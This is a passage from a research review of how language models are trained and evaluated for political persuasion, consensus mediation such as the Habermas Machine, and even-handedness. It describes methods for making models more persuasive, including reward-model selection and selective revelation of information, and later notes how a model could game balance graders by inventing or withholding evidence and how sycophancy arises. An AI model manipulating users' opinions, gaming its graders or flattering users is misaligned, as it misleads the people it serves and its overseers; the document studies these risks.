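Hackenburg and colleagues compared SFT and selection in the largest experiments on AI persuasion so far, published in *Science* in December 2025. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran three studies with UK adults, covering 707 political issues and 76,977 participations. Each person rated a policy on three scales from 0 to 100 and wrote their reasons, then talked with a model for two to ten turns and rated the policy again. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a given position, keep its goal secret and use one of eight randomly assigned strategies, such as storytelling or presenting evidence. Most people in the control groups chatted with a model about something harmless, such as dogs or phones.

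The first study (29,560 participations) compared 13 models on ten issues, then gave people a second conversation, with GPT-4o, on one of 697 other issues. It also supplied the training data. The second study (27,605 participations) tested supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and selection on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B, which have 8 billion and 405 billion weights. It also tested selection on three commercial models, with 12 drafts per turn. The third study (19,812 participations) used only commercial models and 20 drafts per turn.

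To choose examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the team first dropped conversations with six weak models, which had persuaded people less than a single written message from GPT-4o did. They then predicted each person's final opinion from their initial opinion, the issue, their confidence and their background. They kept the quarter of conversations in which the final opinion most exceeded the prediction, using 9,270 for training and 1,032 for checking the result.

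The reward model was a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 56,283 conversations. The paper's main text describes these as additional conversations with GPT-4o, while its supplement describes them as the complete data from the first study. The team cut each conversation off after every turn and trained the model to predict, from the conversation so far, how persuasive the whole conversation would be. Every turn in a conversation therefore had the same final result, so the model had to learn by comparing many conversations which kinds of remark tend to come before a large change. The team also trained it to predict the user's next message, whether the user would give the latest reply a thumbs-up, and how they would rate the conversation, to keep it from memorising the training data.

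The table shows the persuasive effects, in points on the 0 to 100 scale, compared with the control group.

| Model | Drafts when selecting | No persuasion training | SFT | Selection | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 8.4 | – | 8.1 | – |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 12 | 8.6 | – | 8.4 | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 12 | 11.4 | – | 11.5 | – |
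| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 20 | 8.6 | – | 8.9 | – |
| Grok-3 | 20 | 9.1 | – | 9.7 | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 20 | 10.5 | – | 11.8 | – |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 20 | 11.8 | – | 12.7 | – |

Across the two open models, SFT added 0.26 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Selection added 2.32 points, whether or not the model had also gone through SFT. It also made the models slightly less accurate. If the gains added up over the seven turns of an average conversation, selection would have contributed about a third of a point per turn, and ρσ would be about 0.2 points by the formula above. A weak preference for slightly better replies seems to have been enough to produce the total gain because the system applied it at every turn.

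Imitating conversations chosen for their success probably did so little because the choice was mostly luck. Judging from the paper's standard errors, people's final opinions varied by roughly 15 points around what their first opinions would predict, while the best and worst of the eight strategies differed by less than four. Whether a conversation landed in the top quarter therefore depended far more on the person than on anything the model wrote. The reward model had to learn from the same noisy results, but its training data also included the failures, and it could average over tens of thousands of cases. SFT trained the speaker only on the apparent successes, so the speaker copied their features whether or not those features had contributed to the result.

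Selection raised the small Llama model's effect by 51%, from about 6 points to 9, which put it level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg's team conclude that people with little computing power could build a highly persuasive system this way and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. That is plausible, but the scorer that picked the small model's replies was a large model, a version of GPT-4o that the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's service on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Anyone running such a system on a laptop would also need a small scorer that works.

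Commercial models gained much less from selection, which changed their effect by −0.08 points in the second study and +0.80 in the third, a weighted average of 0.63. The two results are compatible, because the second study's margin of error was almost a full point either way. The increase from 12 to 20 drafts can't explain the difference, since it should raise a gain by only 15%.

Hackenburg's team suggest that commercial training makes a model's drafts more alike (a small σ in the formula), which leaves the scorer less to choose from. The scorer was trained largely on GPT-4o's conversations, so it should have scored GPT-4o's drafts at least as accurately as Llama's, which also points to a lack of variety. The team believe their method could be stronger, because all the drafts in a conversation followed the same strategy. Drafts that used different strategies, such as an anecdote and a statistic,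 would vary more.

The biggest difference in persuasiveness between two versions of a model came from OpenAI's own training. Its March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, a larger gain than selection gave any model. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed, but the comparison suggests that a developer can make a model much more persuasive while training it for something else.

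### Why a smaller study favoured imitation

Dalmiere and colleagues' results from October 2026 look like almost the reverse, with a gain of 0.30 standard deviations from imitation and only 0.03 from IPO. The two teams tested different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

One difference is that Dalmiere's participants read texts, each for at least 45 seconds, and could not reply. A single text is enough to show that a model can write a well-built argument. In a conversation, the model must also answer objections and decide what to say next, and the claim-and-argument pairs in Dalmiere's training data contain no examples of this. Hackenburg's reward model, by contrast, was trained on whole conversations and made a new choice at every turn.

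The models also had different starting points. Hackenburg's open models could already hold a conversation, and when prompted to persuade, they moved opinion by 7.3 points before any persuasion training. Dalmiere's comparison model had learned from conspiracy web pages and had far more to gain from training on proper arguments. Perhaps imitation mainly helps weak persuaders catch up. Hackenburg's results hint faintly at this, since SFT raised the small Llama model's effect by 0.8 points and the large one's by 0.2, but the small model's gain is roughly the size of its margin of error.

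Some of the gain may also come from the training instructions. Dalmiere's team trained the conspiracy model to give an opinion that was "helpful, truthful and honest", but told the next version to make the user's text more persuasive.

The lack of benefit from IPO is weaker evidence than it seems. Both training stages used the same arguments, so the model may already have learned most of what it could from them during SFT. With about 175 people in each group, the study also couldn't rule out a moderate benefit. The published averages and spreads are compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.2 standard deviations to a gain of about 0.2. Dalmiere's team say they did not test whether the two versions were equivalent. Their study also didn't include a reward model that selects replies, so it can't contradict Hackenburg's main result.

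GPT-4's failure to beat the neutral text is harder to explain, since it had a persuasive prompt and information about each reader. In Hackenburg's experiments, a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points. Either Dalmiere's GPT-4 texts were unusually poor or the set-up made persuasion hard to detect, perhaps because reading ten texts in a row on ten different subjects tired participants. In either case, the tuned 8-billion-weight model's win over GPT-4 here is weak evidence of how it would compare with a good persuader.

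The 0.30 figure is the difference between the groups divided by the spread of people's changes in opinion, averaged over ten issues. That spread is usually much smaller than the spread of opinions themselves, so the effect looks larger than it would if measured in the ordinary way. The gain was about 0.15 on the study's scale among people who had initially agreed least with the statements and 0.02 among those who had agreed most, who had less room to move. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance, and they added the breakdown by starting opinion after seeing the data.

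### Practising on simulated listeners

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, whereas selection can only choose among replies the model already writes. The model tries out replies, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write those that scored well. This takes many attempts, and 100,000 nine-minute practice conversations would take human listeners 15,000 hours. Some researchers therefore use a second language model as the listener.

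*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) bases its version on Bayesian persuasion, a theory that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. In it, a speaker chooses what information to reveal to a rational listener. For example, a resident might think there is a 30% chance that the car charge would cut traffic, and would support it if that chance reached 50%. If a study simply revealed whether it would, she would support the charge 30% of the time.

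A campaign could instead commission a study that reports success whenever the charge works, and also in three out of every seven cases where it doesn't. The study then reports success 60% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7). Half of those reports are correct, so each one raises her belief that the charge works to 50%, which is enough for her to support it. Even though she knows how the study works and reasons correctly, the campaign has doubled its chance of winning her support, from 30% to 60%. The theory therefore predicts that a good persuader will often reveal only part of what it knows.

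In the experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was the speaker and Llama 3.1 8B the listener. The listener stated its position on a claim by picking one of seven options, from "strongly oppose" (1) to "strongly support" (7). The reward was

$$r(\omega,m,a)=v(a,\omega)-\hat v(\mu_0).$$

Here ω is the true state of the world, m is the speaker's message and a is the option the listener picks afterwards. The function v is that option's value to the speaker, which in this experiment was its number on the seven-point scale. The listener's starting belief is μ₀, and v̂(μ₀) is the value the speaker could expect if the listener acted on that belief alone. The reward is positive when the message gets the speaker more than that expected value.

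Cheng and You used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the speaker's weights to maximise the average reward, and kept the listener's weights fixed. The training used about 2,700 examples from existing collections of human arguments. Afterwards, they also paired the speaker with two listeners not used in training. The table shows the average movement over three rounds, in steps on the seven-point scale.

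| Listener | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The gains carried over to the new listeners, which suggests that the speaker did more than exploit a quirk of one model. With a single message instead of three rounds, it barely moved its training listener (from −0.01 to 0.03). Its three-round score stayed below GPT-4o's 0.62 and far below the 1.27 scored by DeepSeek-R1, a large model from a Chinese company.

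The table also shows that, before any training, the same speaker moved Mistral more than six times as far as it moved Llama. The choice of listener made much more difference than training did, so a step on the scale can't correspond to a fixed change in human opinion. The theory assumes that listeners update their beliefs rationally, and evidently not all of these do.

Simulated listeners can also supply a reward at every turn. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a listener whose belief the researchers read directly from the model's internal state. If b_t is the listener's belief after turn t, the reward for that turn is

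$$r_t=b_t-b_{t-1}.$$

Over a whole conversation, these rewards add up to the final belief minus the first one, so the total is the same as if the speaker had received a single reward at the end. But the speaker also learns which turn changed the listener's belief, which Hackenburg's reward model had to infer from final results. The simulated listener also imitates two human reactions by resisting more strongly under repeated pressure and becoming immune to an argument it has heard too often. The trained speaker again succeeded with listener models that were absent from its training.

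### Does simulated change predict human change?

A speaker that can persuade several language models may still fail to persuade people. Cheng and You used human participants only as judges. Forty-five participants read 149 transcripts and assessed whether the simulated listener had changed its position in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. On the whole, they thought it had. This offers some reassurance that the simulated reactions were plausible, but the study didn't measure whether the same arguments would have changed the participants' own views.

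Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, compared simulated listeners with real ones. They had GPT-5 try to change people's minds and asked them to rate their belief again after each GPT-5 message. The ratings of 44 people barely moved, while those of another 40 moved a long way early on, then drifted partway back. A good simulator should reproduce both patterns, because a speaker model trained on listeners that yield steadily will learn the wrong timing.

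The team built three simulators. The first was a language model prompted to act as the listener, which is how most researchers do it. The second used the same kind of prompt plus a description of how the relevant beliefs connect. In the third, a language model split each message into separate claims, but a fixed mathematical rule determined how far each claim shifted a network of linked beliefs. A language model then put the listener's reply into words.

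As a test, the researchers replaced GPT-5 with a script that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the claim. On average, these bare assertions moved the two prompted listeners further than GPT-5's arguments did. In one debate about internet censorship, the script moved the listener's rating from 0.03 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-5 left it at 0.03. The network-based listener, however, moved less in response to the script than to GPT-5.

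The prompted listeners also shifted more in one direction than the other. When GPT-5 argued for giving felons the vote, the listener with the extra description rose from 0.01 to 0.93. When that listener started at 0.99 and GPT-5 argued against, it stayed at 0.99.

These faults changed which persuader looked best. The team ranked the script against five recent models from OpenAI, xAI, Google, Alibaba and Anthropic. The script came second out of six with one prompted listener, first with the other, and last with the network-based listener. A developer who trained a speaker against either prompted listener could therefore end up with a model that repeatedly asserts its conclusion. Cheng and You's listener was also a prompted language model, so some of their trained speaker's gains may come from the same weakness. Its success with other listeners doesn't rule this out, because different language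 models can share a fault that people don't have.

The network-based listener looks better, but the evidence that it predicts real people is weak. GPT-5.4 rated the listener's conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 64 for the prompted listeners. However, GPT-5.4 is itself a language model, and a listener can seem human without correctly predicting what real people would do.

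In a more direct test, Moore's team used 76 people's beliefs about a single claim and several related ones. They started each simulator with beliefs similar to a real person's and compared the results. The average error was 0.143 for the network-based listener and 0.145 for both prompted ones. Predicting each person's result from another person with similar starting beliefs gave an error of 0.151, so even people who started with similar beliefs ended with different ones. Moore and colleagues treat these small differences as a pilot result and leave testing whether speakers trained on a simulator also persuade people for future work.

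*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) shows how one design can test both kinds of listener. The listener was a perfectly rational program in the first version and a person in the second. The researchers told each person which outcomes to value and removed anyone whose first choice didn't fit those values. This makes the comparison clean, but the participants were playing a part, while someone who has opposed the car charge for years has their own reasons and loyalties.

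For political persuasion, the best evidence that predicted opinion change can guide a model towards real change comes from Hackenburg's reward model, which was trained on results from people and then tested on people. Simulator-trained speakers need the same test, with people randomly assigned to talk to the speaker from before or after training. Such tests are expensive. If opinions have a standard deviation of 15 points, as they did in Hackenburg's studies, a team would need about 3,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point improvement.

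## Training objectives that reward agreement, balance or a wide range of views

A developer who rewards replies that all participants would endorse gets a model that mediates rather than persuades. Other developers reward equal treatment of opposing sides, or faithful statements of each party's position. All of these targets are harder to define than opinion change, which can be measured on a scale from 0 to 100.

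### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known AI mediator, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people will come to agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

In a session, about five people each write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model uses these opinions to draft 16 statements on behalf of the group. A reward model then evaluates each draft alongside each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank all 16. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner.

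The system repeats this to produce several winners, and the participants rank those themselves. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) describes four statements at this stage, selected from 64 drafts. The voting rule picks the group's favourite, and each participant writes a private critique of it. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, which the group ranks. Each person then chooses between the first winner and the revised one. A question takes about 15 minutes, and the participants never talk to each other.

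Both models began as versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind model, and learned from 2,473 people who discussed 1,630 questions. The drafting model (70 billion weights) went through supervised fine-tuning on statements that participants had rated highly. The reward model (1.4 billion) learned from participants' rankings, which the team split into pairs. If $r_i(y)$ is the score it gives statement y for person i, training assumes that this person prefers y to another statement y′ with probability

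$$P_i(y\succ y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i(y)-r_i(y'))}}.$$

Equal scores give each option an even chance of being ranked higher, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit people's rankings.

The team also removed parts of the system to test how much each contributed. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, reports that the simulated vote contributed most to people's endorsement of the statements. Similarly, Hackenburg found that choosing among drafts increased persuasion more than imitating good examples did. The small reward model also outperformed a much larger general-purpose model guided only by a prompt, mainly because the small model had learned from people's rankings on this task.

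### A vote on three drafts

Suppose three residents discuss the car charge. One is the mother whose son has asthma, one drives a van for a living, and one is a cleaner who drives to work before the first bus. The table gives their predicted agreement, from 1 to 7, with each of three drafts.

| Draft | Mother | Van driver | Cleaner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Charge every car and van | 7 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
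| B: Charge cars but exempt work vehicles | 5 | 6 | 3 | 14 |
| C: Traffic policy should be fair to everyone | 4 | 5 | 6 | 15 |

Draft C has the highest total. It would also win under a rule that protects the least satisfied person, because nobody rates it below 4. The Habermas Machine instead uses only the order in which each person ranks the drafts, and compares the drafts two at a time. B beats A because the driver and the cleaner prefer it, and beats C because the mother and the driver prefer it, so the group gets B, which includes a policy.

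This voting rule is the Schulze method. When drafts beat each other in a circle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), it compares chains of victories and measures each chain by its narrowest victory. It also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which matters when one model writes all of them. Using rankings avoids assuming that one person's rating of 6 means the same as another's, and it gives participants less reason to exaggerate their dislike of a draft.

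However, B would lose if the driver thought an exemption would involve too much paperwork and ranked C above it. C, the platitude, would then beat both alternatives. B's victory also does little for the cleaner, whose strong preference for C counts no more than a mild one would. In the critique round, she can point out that no bus runs before her shift, and a revised draft can start the charge at 7 a.m.

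### What happened when people used it

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK, most of them from an online recruitment platform. To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups from 439 participants and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement their group preferred, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words against 105), and length raised ratings, but participants still agreed more with its statements after the researchers adjusted for length.

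Another 155 people, acting as outside judges, rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative. They saw no difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. This is a modest win, given that the human mediators were amateurs and there was no critique round. The machine's practical advantage is speed, since it takes seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

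In three further cohorts with 1,692 participants, people chose the revised statement over the first one 64% to 68% of the time. To check whether they preferred it only because they had worked on it, the team ran another experiment in which a machine that had not seen the critiques wrote some of the later statements. Groups ranked those lower, which suggests that the content of the critiques improved the revisions.

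Opinions also moved closer together. The team measured agreement as the gap between the percentage of members on one side and the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one net switch for every five discussions. In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

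A comparison cohort of 372 people rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, and their agreement did not change, so reading other people's views doesn't by itself explain the convergence. But this cohort also skipped the critique round, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the group statements. Groups converged even in rounds where a human mediator outperformed the AI, which suggests that the convergence came more from the process of private mediation than from anything special about the AI.

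Support for the majority's side grew in 29% to 32% of the rounds that began with disagreement, and support for the minority's side grew in 20% to 26%. The team also placed each text on a scale from "agree" to "disagree" and estimated how much each side's opinions contributed to the group statement. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their opinions received a proportional weight of 0.29 in the first statements and a higher weight of 0.36 in the revised ones.

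The team also held a virtual citizens' assembly with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that organises such events. The assembly's 200 participants were representative of the UK population and met for an hour a week over three weeks. Support rose from 60% to 75% for reducing the prison population, from 39% to 51% for easier entry for asylum seekers, and from 42% to 57% for encouraging national pride, but views on Brexit did not change.

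These are before-and-after figures without a control group, so the machine may not have caused all of the movement. Tessler and colleagues tested whether slanted statements explained the shifts and found no significant relationship (P = 0.15). But the test could have missed a moderate slant. The estimate pointed toward an influence, and their measure of a text's position explained only 41% of the variation in participants' own ratings.

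### Criticisms and later designs

The strongest criticism of endorsement as a measure comes from *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), which argues that high ratings cannot show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or merely received wording that each of them could tolerate. The paper calls the result "underdetermined" rather than wrong, and suggests adding a test such as the Deliberative Reason Index, which checks whether people's agreement on a policy matches their agreement on the reasons behind it. Tessler and colleagues had partly conceded the point, noting that someone may endorse a statement as a fair account of a "settled disagreement" while still disagreeing with much of it. Such endorsement can be useful, but a council shouldn't read it as support for a policy.

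Other critics question the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never made consensus the purpose of deliberation, so a machine that optimises for it may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández examines the idea of democracy built into the design. The choice of voting rule illustrates his concern, because a few lines of code decided whether draft B or draft C would represent the three residents.

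People may also stay away from deliberations that use AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes research in which people were less willing to join one, especially if they were sceptical of the technology. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, call this reluctance an "AI penalty". If sceptics don't take part, even a perfectly fair mediator will produce a statement that leaves out their views.

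The reward model can also introduce unfairness. Tessler and colleagues warn in their follow-up that it may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or explain themselves poorly, which would be like giving only some voters a confusing ballot. They propose letting participants see and correct the predictions. They also point out that the original system checked the drafts for exact duplicates but did nothing else to ensure that they covered a range of views.

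Human attention limits how far such a system can grow, because participants must read, write and come back. In *Habermolt* (2026), AI representatives write and rank the statements on people's behalf. This saves effort but removes a useful safeguard. In the original design, people ranked the shortlisted statements themselves and could overrule the reward model's predictions.

### Training for even-handedness

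When a model is trained to give balanced explanations, no group's approval can serve as the training objective, so the developer must decide what balance means. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets the goal of even-handedness, which means treating opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. The company published it while the Trump administration was campaigning against what it called "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025).

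Anthropic uses both a system prompt and training to make Claude politically even-handed. In the Claude.ai system prompt, it tells the model to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms and, on request, make the best case for most viewpoints. Each side should recognise its own views in what Claude writes. In what it calls character training, Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to reward replies that better match a set of written traits. These include answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal, and avoiding rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views".

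The second trait is in some tension with making the best case for a position on request. It also did not stop Claude models from arguing for a side in Chen and colleagues' persuasion experiments. The even-handedness standards apply to Anthropic's own platforms. Businesses that build on Claude can configure it to reflect their perspectives, within Anthropic's usage policy.

Anthropic measures the result by giving a model paired prompts that make the same kind of request from opposite political sides. For the car charge, one prompt might ask for a persuasive essay in favour and the other for an essay against. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score. The test used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies. Anthropic also measured how often replies acknowledged opposing views and how often models refused. The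 table gives the results published in November 2025.

| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledged opposing views | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

*An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, April 2026) reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With scores this close to the maximum, the test can catch a badly slanted model but is little help in ranking the good ones. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any.

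Using a Claude model to grade Claude models could bias the results. GPT-5 gave the same even-handedness verdict as Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the items they both graded, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. But two models can agree because they make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The two graders disagreed most when grading Llama 4.

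OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) examines how a model responds to the person asking. It covers 100 topics, with five questions on each that range from liberal and emotionally charged, through neutral, to conservative and emotionally charged. GPT-5 graded each reply from 0 (no bias) to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason. A model that flatters left-wing and right-wing users equally can fail this test, but comparing two essays might not reveal that fault.

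The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Charged questions produced more, and charged liberal questions produced more than charged conservative ones. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity also scored above zero.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias, but most replies have nothing to do with politics. If about 4% were political, close to the share that Zu found in public chatbot logs, then fewer than roughly one in 400 political replies would show signs of bias. That rate is still low, but it depends on OpenAI's own grader and the criteria it uses to identify bias. Both companies score single replies, so neither result shows whether a model stays balanced through a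 long argument.

Users can judge a model's slant instead. Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that people overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models, and that a small change to the prompt made many models seem more neutral and more trustworthy, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Perceived slant is worth monitoring, but using it as a training target is riskier, because a model could also seem trustworthy by leaving out facts that its readers dislike.

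### Is there a neutral point?

All these scores depend on someone being able to tell a balanced answer from a slanted one. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, because people disagree about what it is and because training data, algorithms and users all introduce biases. For the car charge, neutral could mean the midpoint between the parties, the view of the average resident, or the conclusion of transport researchers. If one party began demanding a total ban on cars, the midpoint would move even though nothing about traffic had changed.

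Measurements of real models have the same problem. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates, and placed them all to the left of parliament's average position. Nine models also received the official booklets for Swiss referendums and voted on the proposals, but the progressive lean didn't carry over to these votes. Some models' answers also depended on the language of the question, and consistency between languages ranged from 50% to 98%.

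Two models voted no on 83% to 94% of the referendums, whether the proposals came from the left or the right. A model that rejects both kinds of proposal can appear close to the political centre on average, even though it is biased towards the status quo. Training a model until its average position reaches the centre might produce this behaviour.

A standard can be useful without being complete, which answers the objection. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* cites the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and proposes eight ways to approximate it in a single reply, a whole system, or all the models in use. Across all the models in use, several that are open about their different positions could serve the public better than one that claims to have no position.

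Some of these partial standards have right answers. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, asks models whether a given party agreed with, disagreed with or took no side on a proposition. The correct answers come from Wahl-O-Mat, a voting-advice site where the parties stated their own positions. The test covers 4,788 positions of 64 parties over four federal elections. Evaluators can identify a model's errors about a party's position without knowing where the political centre is.

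Equal effort can be checked too, though less objectively, because graders must judge quality. The objection still applies to the choice of which views to include. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where several "legitimate" viewpoints exist, and Anthropic asks for several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. Someone has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate and where consensus is lacking before graders can apply these rules. The sensible response is to publish those decisions with the scores, so that people can dispute a specific choice instead of arguing over whether a model is neutral.

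### Stating many positions faithfully

A model doesn't have to give a neutral view if it can state every party's view accurately. *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on about 100,000 comments that candidates for the Swiss parliament had written on Smartvote, covering some 200 questions over three elections. Each prompt named a party, a language and a question. The preferred reply was a comment by a candidate from that party, and the rejected reply was a comment by a candidate from another party on the same question and in the same language.

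They used a form of preference optimisation called ORPO, which adds a contrast between the two replies to the ordinary SFT loss:

$$\ell_{\text{ORPO}}=\ell_{\text{SFT}}-\lambda\log\frac{R}{1+R},\qquad R=\frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l\mid x)}.$$

As in IPO, y_w is the preferred reply and y_l the rejected one. The odds of a reply are its probability divided by the probability of anything else, and λ sets the weight of the contrast. If the model assigns both comments the same probability, R is 1 and the contrast adds 0.69λ to the loss. If the correct party's comment has nine times the odds of the other, the contrast adds only 0.11λ. Unlike IPO, ORPO needs no reference copy of the model.

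When ChatGPT was only prompted, not tuned, to answer as a member of each party, it gave almost the same answer every time to the question of whether the state should do more for equal educational opportunities. Even for the right-wing Swiss People's Party (SVP), it recommended tuition vouchers for low-income families. The tuned Llama 3 model answered for that party, "Promoting low-achieving pupils is not the solution." For the centre-right FDP, it answered that schools were the cantons' responsibility.

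Across all questions, the ORPO model's answers for different parties had about half as many words in common as ChatGPT's did. The model scored 0.64 on MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely generated text resembles human text. ChatGPT with sample comments in its prompt scored 0.49, Llama 3 with SFT alone scored 0.38, and GPT-4o without samples scored 0.16. Human evaluators preferred the ORPO model's answers in about 60% of comparisons. It tended to win when evaluators chose based on accuracy, but lost slightly more often than it won when they chose based on nuance, perhaps because short campaign comments contain little nuance.

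To produce a balanced overview, Stammbach and colleagues generate one answer per party and have GPT-4o summarise them. This makes errors easier to trace, because a reader can check each party's answer before reading the summary. However, the summary can still favour one party, and generating one answer per party treats a small party the same as a governing party.

*ParliaBench*, a later paper, adds a label such as "Right" beside the party's name in its training examples. The label may help where a party has few speeches in the data, but the model could also use it as a shortcut, as it can with the party's name. A test like *MÖVE* would detect the resulting errors, but a measure of how much the answers differ would give answers with those errors a higher score.

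### How a bad answer can score well

Rewarding a model for writing statements that people endorse can encourage vagueness. The scoring guide in *Agora* (2026), a system for practising consensus-finding with AI personas, scores specificity and justification separately from popularity because a vague statement such as "the wage should be fair" can win high support. The Habermas Machine's statements were informative in groups of five, but Tessler and colleagues expect that seeking endorsement in much larger groups might produce short statements with little substance.

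*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) includes two statements on whether this is a golden age of democracy. One, from a version of the Habermas Machine built from prompts alone, opens by calling the concept "complex and contentious". The original Habermas Machine's statement is much more definite, describing democracy as in danger and "overshadowed by the loud voices of minority groups". That phrase closely follows one participant's opinion, although another participant answered yes to the question. Making a statement less bland can therefore mean presenting some participants' views as the whole group's.

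Majority dominance could get worse with scale. Tessler and colleagues suggest that 1,000 residents could deliberate at 100 virtual tables of ten, with the machine merging the tables' statements in groups of ten and then merging the results. People could inspect every stage, which is an advantage over a single large summary. But a view held by one resident in ten would typically have only one supporter at a table. If the first round of statements left it out, it would be missing from the later rounds, even though 100 people held it. Carrying each table's dissent forward with its statement would reduce this risk.

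Even-handedness scores can reward false balance. Anthropic's grader checks whether both replies offer evidence of similar strength, but on some questions the evidence favors one side. If traffic had fallen in every city that introduced a congestion charge, an honest reply arguing that charges don't reduce traffic would have less evidence to cite. A model could make the two replies look equally well supported by inventing evidence for the weaker side or withholding it from the stronger one. Two equally shallow replies would also match. A separate accuracy score would expose invented evidence, and comparing each reply with the best available case for its side would expose withheld evidence and shallow arguments.

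Training on many viewpoints instead pushes a model towards caricature. In Stammbach's data, a rejected comment comes from another party but may express the same opinion, since parties often agree. ORPO then trains the model to favour one of two comments that agree, and the model may learn to exaggerate whatever makes a party distinctive. If the Greens and the Conservatives both wanted to exempt ambulances from the car charge, a model could score well for variety by having one of them object. Developers could remove pairs that agree before training, because Smartvote records each candidate's yes or no answer alongside the comment.

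## Holding a position over a long conversation

Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests of balance score one reply at a time. But a resident who disagrees with a chatbot's answer about the car charge will often write back. The model then has to answer her objection, stay consistent with what it has already conceded, and change its answer only if she has given it a reason to. She needs to be able to correct its mistake about her own bus route, but if it gives way too easily, it will only repeat her opinions back to her.

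### Sycophancy and stance drift

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answers towards what the user believes or wants to hear, without a good reason such as new evidence. Stance drift is a gradual change in a model's expressed position over a conversation. Sycophancy can cause drift, but a model can also drift because its instructions or its own earlier statements lose influence on its replies.

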